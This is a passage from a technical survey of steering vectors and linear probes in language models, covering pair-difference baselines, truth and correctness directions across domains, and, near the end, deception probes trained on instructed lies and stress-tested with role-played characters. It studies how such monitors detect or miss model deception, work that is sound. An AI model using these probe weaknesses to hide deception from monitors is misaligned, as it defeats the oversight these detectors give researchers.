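$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(a_i^+-a_{\pi(i)}^-\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{\pi(i)}^- = \mu^+-\mu^-$$

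because reordering the negatives doesn't change their sum. The result is the original steering vector, exactly.

The individual differences can change completely, though. For example, suppose two positive activations at $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ are paired with negatives at $(0,5)$ and $(0,-5)$. Both differences are $(1,0)$, so they are parallel. Swapping the partners changes the differences to $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$, which have a cosine similarity of −0.98, but their average is still $(1,0)$.

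So no experiment that uses only the average can show that the vector captures a relation between the halves of a pair. Steering with it, using it as a probe and measuring how far apart it puts the two sets would all give identical results if someone had scrambled the pairs after recording the activations. (Randomly reversing some of the pairs is a different control, and it does change the average.)

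A stable vector isn't evidence of a pair-level relation either. In most of the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500 pairs. So 150 pairs are enough to estimate the difference between the two sets, including any artifacts.

### What the individual differences add

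Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did look at individual pair differences. They built CAA vectors for the same 36 datasets from 250 pairs each, using Llama 2 7B Chat, and measured the cosine similarity between each pair difference and the resulting vector. In the six datasets where steering worked best, the differences agreed closely with the vector. In the six where it worked worst, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it. Datasets with higher agreement also had fewer questions on which steering lowered the model's preference for the intended answer. Steering had this opposite effect on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of those in individual datasets.

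Measuring agreement against the average makes it look higher than measuring it between pairs. Fournier and colleagues derive the relationship for differences scaled to length 1. The average similarity to the mean direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\text{OCS}}$$

With 250 pairs, differences with an average pairwise similarity of 0.10 have an average similarity of 0.32 to their mean. Even unrelated differences have an average similarity of 0.06 to their mean.

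Low agreement is a useful warning that one vector can't represent all the differences, but it can have a harmless cause. Suppose the positive answer is "B" in half the questions and "A" in the rest. Each pair difference is then a vector for the concept plus or minus a vector for the letter. If the letter's vector is perpendicular to the concept's and twice as long, two differences have a cosine similarity of 1 when their letter order matches and −0.6 when it doesn't. The average similarity is only about 0.2, even though the letter cancels out in the steering vector, which points exactly along the concept. A plot of the pairwise similarities would have two peaks, and sorting the pairs by letter would explain them.

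High agreement is harder to interpret. The shuffled-pair test is easy to run on activations, but true pairs have a built-in advantage because both halves of a CAA pair contain the same question. Subtracting one half from the other cancels the question's content in a true pair but not in a shuffled one, so true differences will usually be more parallel, whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives. If every positive answer were ten words longer than its negative, the length difference would pass the test as easily as a difference in honesty would. Passing shows that the pairs are well matched and that something changes consistently within them, but it doesn't identify what changes.

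One could also run a comparison modelled on the mismatched relations, pairing positive examples from one concept's dataset with negative examples from another's and computing the concentration. If these differences were as parallel as the real ones, the agreement in the real data would be weak evidence for the concept. This check matters most for contrasts without natural pairs, such as PubMedQA versus Alpaca, where any pairing is arbitrary and all the agreement comes from the distance between the two collections.

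Braun and colleagues also found evidence that part of a consistent direction can come from the prompt format. They built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. The vectors for a given behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the formats worked about equally well for steering. When two vectors have a similarity of 0.07, at least one of them must consist mostly of something other than a shared direction, no matter how parallel the differences within each format are.

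### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) faced the two-cluster problem when they compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They wanted to know whether the arrow from one input to another, say from a cat to a dog, points the same way in different models. Each model has its own coordinates, so they reduced the activations to a common number of dimensions, rescaled them so that no direction dominated, and rotated one model's activations to match the other's. They fitted the rotation on one set of inputs and took their measurements on another.

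If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two models' activations on input $i$, two of their measures are

$$\text{Cross-Object}=\cos(a_i-b_i,\;a_j-b_j)\qquad \text{Cross-Model}=\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)$$

Cross-Object similarity was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, but it was just as high for untrained networks with random weights. The two models' activations form two clusters with different centres, so every difference vector from one model to the other contains the same shift. Shang and colleagues therefore use the measure as a control.

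In the Cross-Model measure, both ends of each arrow come from the same model, so the centres cancel. The measure was near zero for untrained networks. For trained networks, using each concept's average activation, it was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. Since the untrained networks went through the same processing, the similarity must come from training.

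The four points $a_i$, $a_j$, $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the corners of a quadrilateral, and each measure compares one pair of opposite sides. Pair differences in steering data correspond to the Cross-Object sides, the sides that a gap between clusters can make parallel.

### Random concepts with the same geometry

Baselines also changed a debate about how language models represent hierarchies of concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each word as a possible next word. They argued that a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and birds. It follows that the vector for a parent concept should be at right angles to the difference between a child concept and the parent:

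$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

They found this pattern after whitening the word vectors, which makes them vary equally in every direction. They also found that sibling categories formed the corners of a simplex, which generalises a triangle to more dimensions.

A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran their code on made-up categories, including one with words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and also found right angles and simplices. A reader who drew random words from Gemma's vocabulary got simplices too, although they were smaller than those for animals. The longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replaced the model's word vectors with random ones and found the same patterns. It attributes this to random vectors in 2,048 dimensions already being nearly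 perpendicular, and to whitening, which brings word vectors closer to perpendicular.

It's easy to see how nonsense can satisfy the equation. Suppose all the word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Let $p$ be the average of the $N$ words in a parent category and $c$ the average of some of those same words, chosen for any reason. Then $p\cdot p = 1/N$ and $c\cdot p = 1/N$, so $p\cdot(c-p)=0$. The words in the child category only have to be a subset of the words in the parent. (The follow-up's own example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, and in that case this equation fails, but using averages fixes it.)

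One of the original researchers agreed in the comments that the first version lacked baselines and described the ones in the revised paper. The first baseline gives each concept a random parent, and the cosine is then far from zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, because if parent and child were just perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the difference would be about −0.7, not 0.

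The second baseline shuffles the word vectors among the words, which breaks the link between vector and meaning but keeps each child category inside its parent. The right angles remained, as the algebra predicts. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that some of the child's words were no longer among the parent's. The cosine dropped to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. In the averaging example, the expected value for shuffled vectors is between −0.19 and −0.24 if the parent has two to three times as many words as the child.

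The split-sample result is good evidence that the real geometry doesn't come only from overlapping word lists. The revised paper also supports this, because words left out when estimating a category's vector still scored close to the category's expected value with the real word vectors, but close to zero with shuffled ones. The critics' concern about whitening is still reasonable, since the right angles disappear without it. Park and colleagues reply that their theory requires the transformation.

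The forum post also objected that "joy" and "sadness" came out perpendicular when they should point in opposite directions. The reply was that no separate vector for joy had been estimated for the plot, and that there is no reason to expect opposite directions, since some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. The critics were still concerned about steering, because subtracting a joy vector won't add sadness if the two are perpendicular.

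*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) concluded that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but doesn't have to come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. The paper uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the main directions of variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later. This related pattern occurs in word2vec vectors as well as in language models. A direction can therefore pass the shuffling test and be absent from untrained networks, yet still reflect whatever tends to accompany the concept in text.

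## Transfer between subject areas: truth and correctness directions

Parallel pair differences don't identify what a vector encodes, so a common next step is to build a direction from statements in one domain, such as cities, and test it on statements in another, such as chemistry. If the direction still separates true from false, it must encode something that both domains share, and truth is the obvious candidate. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives transfer more weight than accuracy on familiar data. Earlier truth probes had failed on changes as simple as negation, which suggested that they tracked features that only correlated with truth in their training data.

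The last step is the weak point because datasets from two domains can share an artifact as easily as a concept, especially if the same people or program produced both.

### The toy vector in a second domain

Recall the toy vector, in which a bulleted-list cue outweighs the concept. The cue adds 2.7 to an example's score and the concept only 0.6, so the cue decides the ranking and the concept only breaks ties. Here is how the mixed vector and a pure concept direction would do in four possible second domains. In all but the last, the concept appears in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, as before:

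| Second domain | Cue in positives / negatives | AUROC, mixed vector | AUROC, pure concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue shared | 50% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cue balanced | 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Cue reversed | 20% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cue present, concept equally common in both sets | 50% / 20% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Transfer looks perfect when the domains share the cue, even though the concept makes up only 31% of the vector's squared length. Reversing the cue lowers the score to chance, although the vector still contains the concept and the concept is as common as before. A stronger reversal would push the score below chance.

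A score of 0.65 is ambiguous because it can result from the concept alone or from the cue alone. To tell these cases apart, you have to know how the cue is distributed in the second domain.

Real studies run into the shared-cue problem too. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers to 12 geography questions, and the probe then separated honest from false answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) checked for one such cue. Its probe for specious claims about methodology transferred between three domains with AUROCs of at least 0.58, and the claims in any two domains had at most 17.1% of their tokens in common. That makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, though a few shared words could be enough. The paper also dismisses length, because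 the specious claims were shorter than the plausible ones in every domain. But a difference that goes the same way in every domain is exactly the kind that transfers. (In one of the domains it was only a single word, so it may not have mattered much.)

### A truth direction that reverses under negation

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a reversed cue. The experiment used four forms of each fact: affirmative and true ("The Sun is a star"), affirmative and false ("The Sun is a planet"), and the negated versions of both. Vicidomini subtracted the average activation on false affirmative statements from the average on true ones to get an affirmative truth direction, $t_A$, and did the same with negated statements to get $t_N$.

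In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, $t_A$ had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The direction still carries information about negated statements, but it ranks a false one above a true one 92% of the time. A direction for whether the two nouns in a statement belong together would do the same. It would give "The Sun is not a planet" a low score, even though the statement is true, because "Sun" and "planet" don't belong together.

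The cosine similarity between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, and this is enough to work out how much of each direction survives negation. Scale both to length 1 and split them into a shared part and an opposed part:

$$g=\tfrac12(t_A+t_N),\qquad p=\tfrac12(t_A-t_N),\qquad t_A=g+p,\qquad t_N=g-p$$

The two parts are perpendicular, and $\lVert g\rVert^2=(1-0.415)/2\approx0.29$. So about 71% of the affirmative direction's squared length comes from the part that reverses, which is close to the artifact's share of the toy vector. The affirmative data could not have revealed this, because the two parts always agree there.

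Adding the two directions cancels the part where they oppose each other. The resulting general direction had an improved AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements about new facts. But Vicidomini had used negated statements to build it, so the result shows that it transfers to new facts, not that it transfers to an unfamiliar change of wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes failed under negation and on a different collection of questions, but mostly kept working when the register changed.

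Vicidomini also found that ending statements with a full stop can affect the results. The full stop makes the last token the same in the true and the false statement. Without it, the last token belongs to the answer ("star" or "planet"), and the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. Any score above 0.5 at that layer has to come from the words rather than a judgement of truth, so measuring AUROC there is an easy check for any truth direction.

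### One truth direction or several

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no single truth direction exists. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and used another language model to judge the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct.

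The probes transferred well among three datasets of factual recall, but usually did badly elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the one pair above 0.7 (TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general knowledge) also transferred well. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer and accounted for 35% of the variation in transfer. Training one probe on six of the datasets didn't fix the poor transfer to the seventh, and neither did using the best weighted sum of the six separate probes.

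These probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether a statement is true. A direction that encodes question difficulty could help predict whether an answer is right but be useless for judging whether a statement is true, and difficulty may well differ between arithmetic and biology.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that failed transfer does not rule out a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one domain may miss it. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies. In one, the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. In the other, the prompt asks for statements a dishonest person would make, so true statements count as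 lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which makes sense because its labels are the opposite of literal truth. A probe trained on all the data did well on every type, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists.

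A truth direction that works across domains may be shared by them, or it may be a sum of separate domain-specific directions. Suppose seven domains each have their own truth direction, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Their sum has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$ with each, so it can work to some extent in all seven domains even though they have nothing in common. Azizian and colleagues found something similar. The sum of their seven probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all the data, and both were only slightly worse than the separate probes. Testing on a domain left out of training can distinguish a shared direction from a sum, because the sum has no component for the missing domain.

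By that standard, the best evidence for a shared direction in Ying and colleagues' study is the transfer from one truth type to another, not the joint probe. Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the five sets of statements, so the falsehoods in those four could share patterns specific to that model. Such patterns are a weaker explanation for transfer to the ethical statements, which came from an existing dataset.

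Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions in the same activations by erasing one kind and checking what was left:

1. Train a probe on all the domains, remove its direction from every activation, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. Each of the resulting directions worked across all the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading.
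2. Remove these general directions, along with others that only some of the domains share, and repeat the procedure within each domain. The directions found this way were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

A separate experiment erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one truth type, then retrained probes for the other types. The retrained probes still worked perfectly in their own domains. They transferred well to some other domains and failed completely on the rest, so the truth types seem to have partly overlapping sets of directions.

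This is good evidence that directions of both kinds separate the data, but much weaker evidence that the specific ones encode truth. A direction that separates true from false only among fictional statements might encode fictional truth or a quirk in how Gemini invents false claims about novels. In either case, it would be accurate on fictional statements and useless on other subjects.

Steering gives some independent evidence. Ying and colleagues added the directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured the change in the ratio between the probability of the right answer to a factual question and that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, or about 5% in the ratio, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. These effects are small, and testing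 on factual questions favours directions built from factual statements.

Whether a direction transfers also depends on the model's training. Probes for four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Transfer therefore has to be tested separately in each version of a model.

### Correctness on exams and on sentence completion

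In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a direction from just 50 questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. For each question, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one, then averaged the differences across questions. To answer a new question, they picked the option that lay furthest along the direction. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

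| Test | Source of the direction | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology exam | ARC-Challenge | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry exam | ARC-Challenge | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history exam | ARC-Challenge | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.3 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
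| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The world history result is the most useful success because it rules out a direction that depends on scientific vocabulary. The direction could still depend on exam writers' habits, such as making correct options longer or more specific than wrong ones, which would transfer from science to history too. Always picking the longest option would be an easy baseline for testing the effect of length.

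The large losses on HellaSwag are partly due to a strong baseline rather than a failure of transfer. The task is to pick the most natural continuation of a passage, which the model's own probabilities are well suited to, and even a direction built from HellaSwag fell below the baseline in two of the three models. The ARC direction did 17, 12 and 10 points worse than the HellaSwag direction. Wrong endings in HellaSwag are also odd rather than false, so a direction that encoded only factual correctness would not be expected to identify them.

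TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shows the opposite pattern. The ARC direction produces small gains on it, while the direction from TruthfulQA itself produces very large ones. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The results are consistent with that view, but a distinctive style in TruthfulQA's true answers would produce the same results.

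Armstrong and colleagues also compared their direction, which uses a contrast with wrong answers, with one that subtracts the activation on the question alone. Subtracting the question alone gave differences that were several times more consistent across questions, but accuracy with the resulting direction was much lower (in Gemma, 27.6% against 66.5%). This direction mostly encoded the presence of an answer.

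### How to read a cosine between two domains

Studies of transfer often report the cosine similarity between directions from different domains, and the same number can look large or small depending on the comparison. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, subtracted the average activation on factual answers from the average on hallucinated ones in three datasets. Across three models, the absolute cosine between two datasets' directions ranged from 0.075 to 0.154. Two random vectors in a space of this size have an absolute cosine of about 0.013 on average, from the formula

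$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

with $d\approx4{,}000$ dimensions. Lee and colleagues call the directions nearly orthogonal, but the highest value is also twelve times the random average.

An overlap of 0.154 is far too large to be chance if random vectors are the right comparison, but it is still small. The square of 0.154 is 0.024, so only 2.4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, and whatever the datasets share is a minor part of each vector. The absolute values also omit the sign, and a negative cosine would mean that one dataset's hallucination direction points slightly towards the other's factual answers.

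Random vectors probably give too low a baseline for chance. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so any two differences computed from them will tend to line up along those directions. Ying and colleagues estimated that their activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. With 100 dimensions, the formula gives an average of 0.08. If Lee and colleagues' activations were similarly concentrated, their cosines would be only one to two times what chance would produce. A fairer baseline would come from shuffling the labels within each dataset and recomputing the cosines, or from directions for unrelated contrasts in the same activations.

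The ceiling isn't necessarily 1 either, because each direction is an estimate from a limited number of examples. You can measure the ceiling by splitting one dataset at random, building a direction from each half and taking the cosine between them. For a difference of means, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

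where $n$ is the number of examples per class before the split, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class along one dimension. Harmful and harmless prompts are so far apart in Qwen2.5-1.5B (with $\rho$ between 33 and 61) that 256 prompts per class give a cosine between 0.978 and 0.994. But with $\rho=5$ and 50 examples per class, the same formula gives only 0.17. In that case a cosine of 0.15 between two domains would mean that they agreed almost as well as the data allowed.

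Conversely, a high cosine can hide a real difference between two directions. Varshney compared a refusal direction in a full-precision model with the same direction after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, and found a cosine of 0.965. Directions computed from random halves of the data within the rounded model had a higher cosine, 0.980. The gap was more than twice the spread between splits, so the direction had rotated.

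Once you know the ceiling, you can correct for it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, uses the standard correction for correlations, and a similar one works for cosines:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}},\qquad r=\frac{2r_{1/2}}{1+r_{1/2}}$$

Here $r_{1/2}$ is the cosine between the directions from two halves of a dataset, and $r$ estimates the cosine between directions from two full-sized samples. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA in two by question category and found cosines of 0.842 to 0.855, which gives $r\approx0.92$. If the other datasets are about as reliable, the correction raises 0.154 only to about 0.17, so noise doesn't explain why the directions differ.

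Lee and colleagues argue that the high cosine similarity between directions from the two halves of TruthfulQA suggests that the three datasets contain different types of hallucination, not just different artifacts. But the two halves also share a format, source and labelling conventions, so the artifact explanation predicts the same result. A better test would compare two datasets that differ in hallucination type or format, but not both.

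Detection fell to chance when they removed the direction, which they also count as evidence against an artifact. Removing any difference of means would have this effect, because it gives the two classes the same average activation and therefore the same average on every linear score.

Shared data can inflate a cosine too. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) left out one of four sources at a time, built a direction separating two styles of moral question from the other three, and compared it with the direction from the full training data. The cosines ranged from 0.731 to 0.900, but values this high don't by themselves show that the sources share a direction. If the four sources had perpendicular directions of equal length and contributed equally, the cosine between the sum of three and the sum of all four would still be $\sqrt{3/4}\approx0.87$. In the same paper, keyword matching was more accurate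 than the probe (0.750 vs. 0.594) on text rewritten to remove the obvious cues.

Ying and colleagues propose a different cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is less mysterious than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect in its own domain, any probe whose scores closely follow B's will do well there. The weighted cosine is still the better summary of whether two probes agree in practice. It can't replace a transfer test, though,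 since computing it requires a probe already trained on the second domain.

### A model design: when is a question unanswerable?

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) combined most of these checks to study whether a model's activations show that a question can't be answered. They used two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: math problems with missing information, reading-comprehension questions whose passage lacks the answer, and "known unknowns", which nobody knows the answer to, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?". They trained probes on each dataset in six open models.

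With six datasets, a full train-by-test matrix has 36 cells, of which 30 measure transfer. Testing every pair in both directions prevents a researcher from reporting only the pairs that worked. Kamiński and colleagues froze each probe, including the scaling of its inputs, before applying it to another dataset. Transfer was good between the two math datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two reading datasets, at 0.77 to 0.90. But probes trained on SelfAware, one of the known-unknowns datasets, were close to chance on one of the math datasets (0.46 to 0.57), despite an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself.

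They also trained a probe on all but one domain and tested it on the held-out domain, which guards against the sum-of-directions problem. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the held-out AUROC was 0.73 on math, 0.92 on reading comprehension and 0.86 on known unknowns. These figures are upper bounds because they come from whichever layer did best on the held-out domain.

The poor transfer from known unknowns to math seems to show that models represent the two separately, but Kamiński and colleagues found that word counts alone could predict the known-unknowns labels. Their word-count classifier, which weighted rarer words more heavily, had an AUROC of 0.94 on each of the two known-unknowns datasets, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. Both datasets took their answerable questions from ordinary trivia and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the labels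 coincided with a difference in genre. Good transfer between them would therefore not be evidence of a concept in the model. On datasets of minimally edited pairs, the classifier's AUROCs were only 0.24 and 0.48.

To remove this cue, they used lexical residualization. They learned to predict each activation $h$ from the text's word counts $w$ and kept only the remainder:

$$h_{\text{res}}=h-\hat h(w)$$

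They fitted the prediction on the training data alone and then trained new probes on the remainders. Probes trained and tested on SelfAware still had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, so its activations contained more than word counts could predict. More surprisingly, transfer from SelfAware to math improved in all six models, rising from 0.51 to 0.80 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The original probe had apparently relied on genre words that didn't help with math problems and hid a signal that did transfer, as can happen in the toy example when the cue is reversed.

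Some words do indicate that a question is unanswerable, and residualization discards that information along with the artifact. It also does not remove cues that word counts don't predict, such as word order.

Kamiński and colleagues measured the angle between directions from split halves of each dataset, which was 14 to 29 degrees (cosines of 0.97 to 0.87). The angles between known unknowns and the other domains were well above this range, and known unknowns were further from math and reading comprehension than those two were from each other. But after whitening, that extra distance disappeared in all six models.

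The researchers also wrote down how they would interpret each main result before running the analysis. Before the first transfer test, for example, they decided that an average transfer AUROC of 0.65 or less, or a drop of at least 0.20 from the in-domain score, would count as evidence of separate representations. Four of the six models met this rule, and all six did when each probe's layer was chosen from its own training data. The record is in the researchers' own repository, and in several cases they ran the analysis within minutes of writing the rule, so the record protects more against reinterpreting results than against choosing a poor rule. One rule was unfair because it compared residualized scores with raw ones. All six models passed it, but only four passed when both sets of scores were residualized.

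Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the signal transfers between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, and that whether known unknowns are separate remains unresolved. A study that used only the first matrix could have reported a separate direction.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a general way to use baselines like the word counts. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input can achieve, the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows, and the useful number is how far a probe gets from one to the other:

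$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Both limits can change with the domain. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several noisy studies, then tested them on data in which noise made up more of the variation. The probe's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in a quantity that it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in $R^2$ was not a failure of transfer.

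A direction with a good AUROC in a new domain may still not be ready for use there, because AUROC depends only on how examples are ranked, and a monitor also needs a threshold. Kamiński and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on some domains and used them in others to decide when two models should decline to answer. The probes flagged 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the questions in one reading dataset, although they usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance. Varshney reproduced the problem in a simulation by shifting every score by the same amount. AUROC didn't change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy after a large shift, but that requires labelled examples from the new domain.

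## Transfer from staged examples to a model's own conduct

Vectors for safety-relevant behaviour usually come from staged examples. Researchers tell a model to lie, give it a character to play or have it write stories about desperate people. They then treat the resulting vector as a sign of how the model behaves outside these staged settings. This inference can fail in the same way as transfer from examples about cities to examples about chemistry, because the staging also separates the two sets of examples.

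Researchers stage lies because they need examples with known labels, and models rarely lie unprompted in a way that anyone can confirm. But when only the positive examples contain an instruction to deceive, the vector encodes that instruction too.

### A probe built from innocent sentences

Several later studies retest a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which learns from the instruction alone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The same factual statement follows two different system prompts (text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message), one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the text stops at something like "The blue whale is the..." before it says anything true or false.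 The probe learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the resulting direction as the intent to deceive, but it could also be a trace of the word "deceptive" a few lines earlier. The training data can't separate these explanations, so the evidence has to come from transfer. In the original results, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading, where the model deceived without being instructed to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the headline claim as catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. When they repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so most of the evidence for transfer still holds.

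### Lie detectors and characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three open models answer factual yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who are wrong about the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. After checking by hand, they had 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not playing a character counts as lying.

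They first scored each answer after the system prompt that had produced it. Most of the earlier probes did well, but a probe could succeed on this test just by detecting a character's prompt, since every false answer followed one. So they also scored both answers after the character's prompt, which then gave no information about which answer was true. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on these two tests and three others explained below.

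| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared character prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
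| An earlier version of those instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and deceptive replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
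| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, described below | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first nine rows cover eight earlier probes and a chat version of one of them. With a shared prompt, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both then tended to give the falsehood a higher honesty score.

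To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which the true answer goes against a cue that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to produce the false answer.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt doesn't tell the character to say so.
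- **Compliance.** The question is "What is 7+6?" and the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

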